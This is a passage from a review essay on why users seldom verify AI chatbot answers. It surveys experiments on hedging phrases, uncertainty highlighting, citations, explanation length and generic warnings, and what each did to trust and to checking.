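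Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin also measured checking directly, by listing the readings an operator would need to open to confirm the system's diagnosis of a fault and recording which ones the operator opened. In one experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced alarms that failed to go off, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they became no less complacent about the diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often.

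Being told about failures therefore had less effect than experiencing them, which is discouraging for uncertainty displays. But unlike a general warning, a display singles out particular answers. It may also have been reasonable to keep trusting the diagnoses, since all the failures in training were missed alarms.

Counting the readings that people opened is clearly better than counting the faults they missed, but it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. It still uses complete verification as the standard, and checking everything isn't always worth the effort. An operator with three other tasks might do best to open half the readings and accept the risk.

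The same objection applies to the 21 people in the medical experiment who did not check. Participants earned $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute, and the paper mentions no bonus for correct answers. If the payment was a fixed sum, as is usual on Prolific, a two-minute check took time worth 40 cents at that rate. Suppose a participant thought the answer had a 50% chance of being wrong and a check had a 40% chance of exposing the error if there was one. The check would be worth her time only if being right on that one question was worth at least $2 to her, in a study that paid about $4.76 in total. Many participants checked anyway, presumably because they were conscientious or curious, or took medical questions seriously, and those who didn't may have cared less.

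Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance describes, proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Under the checking rule, the person's p may have been too low, or it may have been accurate but still below the level at which they would act. Blind trust means that p is too low, so it can explain only the first kind of case.

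### Why a fluent answer seems true

So far, we have treated p as a belief that people form by weighing evidence, but psychologists have found that it also depends on how easy a statement is to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were either easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. Repetition has a similar effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true when they had encountered them in an earlier session.

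Ease of reading is a reasonable cue to truth, because people tend to hear true statements more often than any particular false one. People can also unlearn it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007), people trained on material in which the easily read statements were false began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Language models write smoothly whether or not the content is correct, which weakens the cue but doesn't reverse it.

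These experiments used single sentences on topics unfamiliar to most people, and the effect may be smaller when a reader has two paragraphs of argument to consider and a search panel beside them. If the effect does carry over, fluency and the display move p in opposite directions. The score should still have some effect, but people would need to see a higher score to doubt a polished answer than to doubt a clumsy one.

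There is little evidence that making doubtful text harder to read would get people to slow down and check it. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reported that people solved more trick questions when the font was hard to read. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect. In the medical experiment, some participants called the coloured words "visual noise" that made the text harder to read, but that display didn't prompt more checking.

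### When to stop looking

A reader who has some doubts about an answer still has to decide whether to check it. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, asked people to solve reasoning problems by giving the first answer that came to mind and rating how right it felt. Participants could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. When the first answer felt right, they spent less time rethinking it and changed it less often. Answers that came quickly tended to feel more right, so ease seems to contribute to that feeling.

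The feeling of rightness in that experiment was about people's own answers. It applies to a chatbot's answer only if the reader adopts that answer as her own, perhaps because the explanation makes sense and she can't think of an objection. If so, an uncertainty display should work best when people see it before they have settled on the answer. The spironolactone score was below two paragraphs of explanation, so many readers may have made up their minds before they reached it.

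According to the sufficiency principle, which Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly set out in 1989, people keep thinking about a question, or looking for information, until they are as confident as they want to be. Someone who wants to be 80% sure and feels 85% sure after reading an answer will stop. If an uncertainty display lowers her confidence to 60%, she has a reason to continue, but someone who only wanted to be 50% sure would not.

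Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991), in *Promoting Systematic Processing in Low-Motivation Settings*, found some support for this. People who had little reason to care about a product normally judged it by whether other consumers liked it. When the product's description contradicted those consumers' opinions, people read the description more carefully. The contradiction apparently reduced their confidence below even the modest level they were aiming for. An uncertainty score that contradicts a confident answer might lower users' confidence in the same way.

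The sufficiency principle and the checking rule are closely related. The rule implies that people should check until their confidence reaches 1 − c/(d × L), which is about 92% for David, 50% for Frank and 33% for Eva. These could be their target levels under the sufficiency principle. However, the rule assumes that a person's target depends on c, d and L and that her confidence reflects the evidence, whereas under the sufficiency principle the target may be a habit and the confidence may come from how smoothly a paragraph reads.

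Both ideas assume that people stop because they feel sure enough. They may also stop because nothing seems to be missing. *Cognitive Stopping Rules for Terminating Information Search in Online Tasks* (Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe, 2007) describes several ways people decide that a search is over. They may stop when they have gathered a certain amount of information, when new information adds little, when their understanding no longer changes, or when they have covered every item on a mental list.

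The reader of the spironolactone answer might have wanted to know what the drug does, why it would help with acne and whether the regulator has approved it for that. The AI's answer covered all three. She probably didn't also ask herself whether any of it was false, because people think of what they want to know about the subject, and that question is about the answer.

This matters for the second reason users gave. If a complete-looking answer stops people from checking by making them more confident, then perceived completeness is one cause of a low p, and there is little reason to treat it as an alternative explanation to trust. A display that raised p enough would get these people to check. But if people stop because they have covered their list, a reader could agree that the answer has a 55% chance of being wrong and still not open a link, because it doesn't occur to her that anything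 is left to find. A percentage would do little to make her check. She would be more likely to respond to a display that added an item to her list, such as "this answer cites no source for the claim about FDA approval".

### Telling the explanations apart

There are therefore at least five possible reasons why someone who sees a high uncertainty score doesn't check the answer. Two of them, blind trust and the sense that the answer is complete, match what users said. The others are that checking takes too much effort for what is at stake, that the user doubts it would help, and that the user distrusts the uncertainty display. Several may apply to the same person. Later experiments have varied the effort of checking and the length of answers, but changing either can affect checking for more than one of these reasons, so it is important to measure how likely users think an error is as well as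 whether they click to check.

In the table's hypothetical study, a researcher shows similar people the same answer, with an uncertainty score of either 5% or 55%, and asks each how likely the answer is to be wrong.

| Explanation | Believed chance of error when the score is higher | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | Stays low | People say that the score is usually a good guide to errors, but their own estimate for this answer is the same at 5% and 55% |
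| Perceived completeness | May rise | Pointing out a gap in the answer makes people check more, even though their estimate of the chance of error, the stakes and the effort of checking stay the same |
| Cost of checking | Rises | People check once it takes less effort or a mistake would cost them more |
| Doubt that checking helps | Rises | People don't check even when it is quick and a mistake would be costly, but do so when they get a source that they expect to settle the question |
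| Distrust of the display | Stays the same | People say that the score is meaningless, and their estimates begin to follow it once they have seen evidence that it predicts errors |

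## Experiments that vary how the AI states its uncertainty

Most experiments on uncertainty displays have asked people how much they trust an answer, or recorded whether they agreed with the AI, without measuring whether they checked the answer. One experiment that did measure checking tested hedging phrases, and Villavicencio and colleagues took most of their measures from it.

### Hedging in words

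*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. The first group saw no hedging. In the second, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group answered without the AI. Everyone could use any other source.

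First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, to 77.6% and 67.9%, but these smaller changes could be due to chance. The table compares answers with and without a hedge within each group. Its figures are estimates from statistical models, and the two rows that separate right from wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis.

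| | First-person group, no hedge | First-person group, hedge | Impersonal group, no hedge | Impersonal group, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.44 | 3.95 | 3.65 |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 56.4% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 73.2% | 57.4% | 79.7% | 62.9% |
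| Said they searched the web | 23.0% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. This helps explain why people also accepted fewer right answers when they were hedged. The drop was somewhat larger for wrong answers, so people must have used some knowledge or checking of their own.

Impersonal hedges lowered people's agreement with the hedged answers more than first-person hedges did, but only the first-person group was reliably more accurate than people who saw no hedges. Perhaps reading "I'm not sure" a few times made people more careful with all the answers. On answers without a hedge, the first-person group was right 73.6% of the time, against 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges, even though the wording was identical. These figures come from two separate statistical models and groups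 of about 100 people, so chance could explain part of the gap.

People still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers, but that overstates the AI's influence, because people without the AI gave the same wrong answers 35% of the time. Relative to that baseline, unhedged answers misled people on about 32 of every 100 questions the AI got wrong, and answers with a first-person hedge misled them on about 13.

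The evidence on checking is mixed. People reported searching the web more often after a first-person hedge. They also reported more searches after an impersonal hedge, but that increase could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared whole groups, they found no reliable difference in reported searches or recorded link clicks. In every group that saw the AI, participants opened a link for roughly a third of the answers but reported reading the links for about two thirds. One participant explained that a link title agreeing with the AI was enough confirmation, a quick check that click counts miss.

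The presence of an AI answer mattered far more than its wording. People without the AI said they had searched the web for 92.9% of their answers, compared with 19.1% for people who saw AI answers without hedges. The AI's links replaced some of these searches but were less effective, since the group without the AI was more accurate (74.2%) and faster. A more accurate AI could easily reverse that result.

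People also disagreed about what a hedge means. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI could not answer that particular question, for example because it found conflicting information. Only five described the hedge as encouragement to check. A few thought it was there to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human, and someone who sees it as a legal precaution has little reason to check the answer.

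These hedges worked better than the red bar and percentage that Villavicencio and colleagues used, possibly because they appeared earlier in the response. The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start, so people saw the uncertainty before the explanation and had to read on to learn the AI's answer. The red bar appeared only after the explanation. The hedging experiment also had more overreliance to reduce. Without any display of uncertainty, people accepted 67% of the wrong answers in that experiment, compared with 51.7% in the later red-bar experiment.

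### Coloured text and citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The wording of the answers was the same for everyone, but the presentation varied. One group saw coloured highlighting, which was green where Google had found similar content elsewhere and orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant.

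Highlighting answers in orange, or in both orange and green, lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But nobody saw green alone, and nearly all of the drop seems to have come from answers with only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower for those answers than for answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions equally often, the averages imply that trust fell by about 0.33 points with orange alone and hardly changed with both.

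People who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each question. If doubt had led them to check, they should have spent more. The answers had no links, so checking meant opening another tab, but the page timer would presumably have counted that time too. People may have skipped the orange sentences or dismissed the answer. They were paid a fixed $2.40 to rate answers and did not have to act on them, so they had little reason to find out which sentences were true.

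Trust hardly predicted effort. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, and trust explained roughly 0.1% of the variation in time. Li and Aral also report that people with more trust clicked more, but the count includes every click on the page, even those needed to rate the answer, so it doesn't measure checking.

Another group saw the answers with citations and links, which raised trust by 0.09 points. To find out whether people noticed bad citations, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, but trust did not reliably change. People with citations spent about six seconds longer on each question and made about one extra click for every three questions, which is too few for most of them to have opened most of the links.

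Replacing a link did not change the answer's text, so people who missed the replacement had not necessarily accepted a false claim. One of Google's unaltered answers is a better test of whether people trust an answer that contains an error. When asked how governments fight inflation, the AI included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Citations raised trust in this answer too.

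The trust score in this experiment was the average of five ratings, for how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, and roughly half of the variation in the completeness ratings reflected the same general attitude as the other four. Users who say they trusted the AI and users who say its answer seemed complete may therefore be describing much the same impression. The other half of the variation could reflect a separate sense of completeness, but averaging the ratings would hide it.

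### Flagging doubtful text or removing it

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate numbers from images. People answered alone, then again after receiving the AI's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or as an implicit answer that left the reader to work out the AI's conclusion. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice.

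The likely reason is that people also rejected more good advice. Ben, for example, accepted 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 64 of its 80 right ones. If a warning makes him reject a quarter of the answers he would have accepted, he accepts only 12 wrong answers, and his overreliance falls from 80% to 60%. But he also accepts only 48 right ones, so his score falls from 68 to 56. Readers can't check a logic question against an outside source, so unless they can redo the reasoning, a warning can only make them reject more answers.

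Developers could avoid this by removing the doubtful text. Some users seem to expect that. In an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes". *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested the idea with 148 people, who used AI-written biographies to answer questions. One version highlighted the doubtful statements in orange, and another highlighted the reliable ones in blue. A third replaced the doubtful statements with "[..]". A fourth made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

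People trusted the AI more when the doubtful statements were removed or made vague than when they were visible, and they did not rate the answers as worse. The extra trust was reasonable in this experiment because the edited answers were more accurate. Human annotators had identified the false statements, and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic system would miss some errors and leave them in answers that looked free of errors. The quality ratings suggest that an answer can lose information without seeming less satisfactory.

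Readers sometimes notice vague text. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in AI-written passages. Both vague statements and very specific details aroused suspicion. But these readers were told to look for problems, unlike most people reading a chatbot's answer.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

Most of these experiments used one kind of question. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds, with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about houseplant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Below the answer, people saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage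 (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing.

On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. If they had read "30%" as the chance that the answer was right, the difference should have been far larger. This is closer to blind trust than anything in the hedging experiment. But some people in separate interviews did not understand confidence as the chance of being right, so many participants may have misread the mark or given it little weight.

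People were no better at judging the answers themselves. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the group with no display had a gap in confidence between right and wrong answers almost ten times as large as this one. That group had links and a search panel beside the answer, while the people in this experiment had a picture. The questions also differed, but people seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones mainly by looking things up, and only a little by reading carefully.

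The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct, after which the kind of display no longer affected trust. The displays can still be useful before people know the truth, which is the only time they need them. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. People readily lost trust in the chatbot once they had clear evidence of an error, but they apparently did not treat a confidence label as such evidence.

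Warren and colleagues also asked people whether the chatbot provided enough information to judge its answer. Ratings did not differ reliably between high and low confidence marks (3.43 and 3.39), although the marks slightly changed how accurate the answer seemed. A warning may therefore lower trust in an answer while leaving people just as satisfied with the information provided. People who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence gave the highest rating, 3.50, which was reliably above the 3.34 for the confidence bubble. They could not open the sources, because the icons were part of a screenshot.

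People judged the medical answers less accurate than the other two kinds, whichever display they saw. They were apparently already cautious about medical answers before the experiment, and the same may have been true in the medical experiments on hedges and scores.

### Warnings that apply to every answer

ChatGPT's interface displays the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak and colleagues, in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on medical students. The students diagnosed cases with signs of two conditions, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had not chosen. After reading it, 15.3% changed their diagnosis without the warning and 15.9% with it.

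The title claims slightly more than the data support, because the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a student switching. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial measured how easily students gave way rather than whether they caught errors. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* relays the trial researchers' explanation for the result, which is that students already gave ChatGPT's advice much less weight than people usually give to advice, so a warning could not lower their trust much further.

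Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same warning with a one-sided article they had ChatGPT write in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. People who read the article agreed more with the theory than people who read an unrelated one, whether or not they saw the warning. The warning did not reliably change their trust in AI.

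In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, a longer text about why AI systems produce biased or invented information lowered general trust. In the first, the article still persuaded people just as much. In the second, it persuaded them somewhat less, but the difference could have been due to chance. Telling people afterwards that fact-checkers had found the article misleading, and summarising the criticisms of the theory, reduced the article's influence. When people received both the general text and the specific correction, the researchers could no longer detect any influence.

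Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had lost trust in AI did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. Doubting a source gives readers a reason to look for a flaw but does not help them find one. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes similar problems with warnings about misleading media. These warnings seldom remove the media's influence and sometimes make people sceptical in general.

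Another weakness of a permanent warning is that it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. Suppose Clara, who trusts the AI, reads the warning and raises her estimate of the chance of error from 5% to 10%. Her threshold for checking is about 8%, so she should now check every answer of this kind. If 10% is accurate, nine out of ten checks will find nothing wrong, and she may well stop reading the warning long before she has found many errors.

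### From doubt to a check

The clearest sign that displaying uncertainty prompted checking is that people reported more web searches after a first-person hedge. In that experiment, the hedge applied to one answer and came before the explanation, and people had to submit an answer that could be right or wrong. The experiment did not vary these conditions separately, so it is unclear which mattered. Some people may have reported searches they never made because they thought they should have searched, but people also spent longer on answers with impersonal hedges, which suggests real caution.

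Telling people what to check probably also helps. Mei and colleagues' system picks out passages worth inspecting, explains what is doubtful about each and suggests what to do next. In a test with 18 people who had limited capacity to check a long AI answer, the system made checking more efficient and less tiring than plain confidence marks did. However, checking was their assigned task, so the result concerns people who have already decided to check.

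When people have no source at hand or nothing at stake, an uncertainty display is more likely to lower their confidence without leading them to check the answer. The orange highlighting made people trust the answers less and spend less time on them. In the law school questions, people who doubted the advice could do little except reject it. If a study measured only trust or agreement, both results would look like partial successes, although neither shows that anyone looked anything up.

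Displays can also reassure people by giving the impression that someone has already checked the answer. Citations raised trust even when a link was bad, and the argument map reduced checking without raising agreement. Hedging some answers may also make the unhedged ones look safer. One participant in the hedging experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct". People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% among people who never saw a hedge, though a difference this small could be chance.

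These findings count against the idea that the typical user trusts AI blindly. The strongest evidence is that the same people, using the same AI, had less confidence in its hedged answers than in its other answers. The effect of orange highlighting also supports this conclusion. The fall in trust after a general warning is not relevant, because blind trust is about how people respond to evidence about a particular answer.

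Average trust can fall even if a minority's trust does not change. Confidence in the AI's answers fell by an average of 0.44 points after a first-person hedge. If 15% of people had ignored the hedges, a fall of only 0.52 points among everyone else would have produced the same average. The 21 people who did not check in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues were about 15% of those who saw a display, so blind trust could be common among people like them and barely affect the average. To find out, researchers would need to report how each person's confidence changed, and whether the people who accepted a doubtful answer without checking were the ones whose confidence had stayed the same.

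## Experiments that vary the length, fluency and sources of the answer

The participant who wrote that the AI tool had summarised all the key information had just read eight smoothly written answers with links beneath them. An answer can look comprehensive because it is long, reads well, has tidy headings and lists, or cites many sources, but none of these makes it right. The spironolactone answer was wrong in its first word, and two more paragraphs of explanation would not have corrected it. To find out which of these properties persuades people, researchers need to change one and keep the others and the accuracy the same. That is difficult because a longer answer usually gives more reasons too.

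### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to varying only the length of the explanation. They showed 179 people three language models' answers to trivia and exam questions, with explanations of three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". At each length, the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

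People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If we pick at random one right and one wrong answer rated by the same person, the right one has the higher confidence rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own word probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

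Most participants did not know enough to judge the explanations. When they answered multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

People were least confident when the AI wrote that it was not sure, though a long explanation could undo part of that effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording matched the model's real confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. The experiment did not measure whether people checked the AI's answers, and the researchers told them not to look up the trivia answers.

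### What an explanation changes

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people opened sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation of up to a paragraph, three source links, or both. The researchers asked participants not to search the web, so the links were the only way to check.

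| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| How well the response justified a right answer (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| How well the response justified a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question after a right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
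| Wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Opened a link after a right answer | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link after a wrong answer | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot test, so the wrong answer was often the one a person would have guessed anyway.

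Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The increase for wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%, could on its own be due to chance. Explanations had a far larger effect on how good the response seemed. People thought the explanations justified wrong answers just as well as right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

The follow-up question is this experiment's closest measure of the second reason users gave for not checking. To skip it, participants had to choose an option that began "I'm satisfied with the current response". For wrong answers without links, the share who chose this option rose from 35% to 72% when Theta gave an explanation. One participant wrote that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Explanations therefore increased people's satisfaction far more than they changed which answer people chose.

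But people can want to ask Theta another question without wanting to check its answer. After a bare "yes", they might naturally ask "why?", and an explanation removes the need to ask. Clicks on the links are a better measure of checking. People opened a link for about 28% of answers without an explanation and about 24% of answers with one, a difference just short of statistical significance. A fuller answer may discourage some people from checking, but the effect here was small.

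One reason is that, of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could, so any effect of the explanations on whether people checked must have come from the remaining 74. The 189 didn't open a link even when the response was a single sentence, so a complete-looking explanation is unlikely to be the main reason they didn't check. Everyone received the same payment, and many people may have thought that a trivia question wasn't worth checking.

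Explanations can also give people reasons for doubt. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions might explain the gap. Still, people accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations and rated their justification 5.13 out of 7.

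### Links that few people open

In the same experiment, links reduced how often people accepted wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2% when the answer had no explanation and from 82.8% to 76.9% when it had one. Links also made people's satisfaction depend more on whether the answer was correct. When they saw an explanation without links, people were as likely to be satisfied with a wrong answer as with a right one, but when links were included, they wanted to ask a follow-up question more often if the answer was wrong.

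Opening a link seems to have helped somewhat. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because the people who opened links were more careful in general. Even they usually gave the wrong answer, although the researchers had found the links to be real, relevant and mostly accurate.

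Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), tested how irrelevant citations affect trust. About 300 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw either one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got web pages that the researchers had found by searching Google for the text of the answer, and the rest got citations taken at random from other participants' questions.

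People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if someone moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. People might notice from the address that a source has nothing to do with the question, but they learn almost nothing about whether the answer is true. Even by this generous measure, people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. They checked more often when an answer had five citations.

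People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they had looked at. The researchers take this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unsupervised. If so, trusting the AI is a plausible reason for not checking its answers. But checking may instead have lowered trust, because people who saw that a citation's address was irrelevant had a reason to lower their rating. Answers with random citations that people had looked at scored 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). Looking at a bad citation therefore seems to have removed the extra trust gained from having one, without making people distrust the answer.

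Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust whether or not they were relevant, and Li and Aral found the same with Google's AI summaries. Kim and colleagues found that links led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also raised their ratings of how well the response justified a wrong answer, from 2.81 to 3.90. These results are compatible because links can make an answer look better to everyone while helping the minority who open them to catch errors. The overall effect depends on how many people open the links and how good the sources are.

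### Fluency and layout

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate three short summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some were false. One credited the start of silk production to an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which the researchers had invented. They matched the false summaries to the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. When people saw only the text, they rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

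Zhang and colleagues call this a "Fluency Trap", in which people treat polished writing as a sign of truth. Some participants' comments fit that description. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". However, every summary in the experiment was fluent. Without clumsy versions of the same texts, we can't tell whether fluency raised the ratings or whether people who knew nothing about a subject simply gave middling scores. The true and false summaries shown without a label are also hard to compare, because different people rated them and they covered different subjects. The false ones were about silk and matcha, while the true one was about quantum computing, which may just sound less believable.

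The researchers also tested a panel beside the text that listed sources and showed how many of the text's claims had been verified, such as "5 / 5". With the panel, true summaries scored 8.08 and false ones 3.93. With only a label saying that AI had written the text, the scores were closer, at 6.70 and 5.04. But the panel was a mock-up that was always right. When the researchers tried an automatic version on 200 AI answers, its score barely distinguished true answers from false ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the right one 53.5% of the time. If people believe the panel as readily when it is wrong, it will also reassure them about false answers.

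There is less evidence about layout. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected users' votes on pairs of AI answers. For tasks such as editing a text, users tended to prefer a model without web search to the same model with it. The researchers noticed that the preferred answers often had headings and numbered or bulleted lists, and suggested that presentation may have influenced the votes. The two versions could have differed in other ways, so an experiment that varies only the layout is still needed.

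The table sets out how well each of these studies isolated the property in question, and whether it recorded any kind of checking.

| Property of the answer | Study | Did it vary this property alone? | Measure of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Steyvers and colleagues | Nearly, but longer explanations also gave more reasons | None |
| Having an explanation | Kim and colleagues | Yes, although adding one also made the response longer | Opening links |
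| Fluency | Zhang and colleagues | No, every text was fluent | None |
| Layout | Miroyan and colleagues | No | None |
| Having links | Kim and colleagues | Yes | Opening links |
| Number of citations | Ding and colleagues | Yes, one or five | Moving the mouse over a citation |

### Satisfied users and wrong answers

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of whether satisfaction with an answer is a good guide to its correctness, and so a good reason to stop looking. In its car-buying experiment, 90 people imagined running a delivery service and chose one car from each of five pairs. The better car was always the one with more cargo space for its length. About half the participants used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which replied in sentences, and the others used an ordinary search engine. The fifth pair included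 a car whose cargo space the AI often got wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | AI search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 4.41 | 3.10 |
| Time per decision | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Searches per decision | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choice on the first four pairs | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choice on the fifth pair | 47% | 93% |

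With the AI tool, people made equally good choices on the first four pairs of cars in half the time. On the fifth, its users were right about as often as if they had guessed, but the paper's breakdown of their searches implies that their choices followed the information they received: of the 51 users, all 27 who received the wrong information chose the wrong car, and all 24 who received the right information chose the right one. Nobody who received a wrong answer searched again to check it, although the error gave a large car an abnormally small cargo space, as the 2023 version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, points out.

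Users of the AI tool also rated its results as no less reliable than users of ordinary search rated theirs. Their satisfaction is understandable, because the tool was quick and easy to use, nobody told them about the error, and they gave one rating for a whole session in which most of the answers had been right. A closer test would compare the satisfaction of the 27 misled users with that of the other 24.

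The experiment doesn't show that satisfaction caused people to skip checking. People using ordinary search had to read web pages or extracts from them to find the figures, so they saw sources whether or not they had doubts. The AI tool gave no links, so its users would have had to open another tab to find a source. Part of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from what each tool showed people, not from any decision about whether to check.

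A second experiment, with 120 people, provides better evidence on that decision, because everyone used an AI tool and only the highlighting differed. In two of the three groups, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. For one of these groups, it also highlighted the more probable numbers in green. On a comparison that the AI was likely to get wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% did with red alone, and 58% did with red and green.

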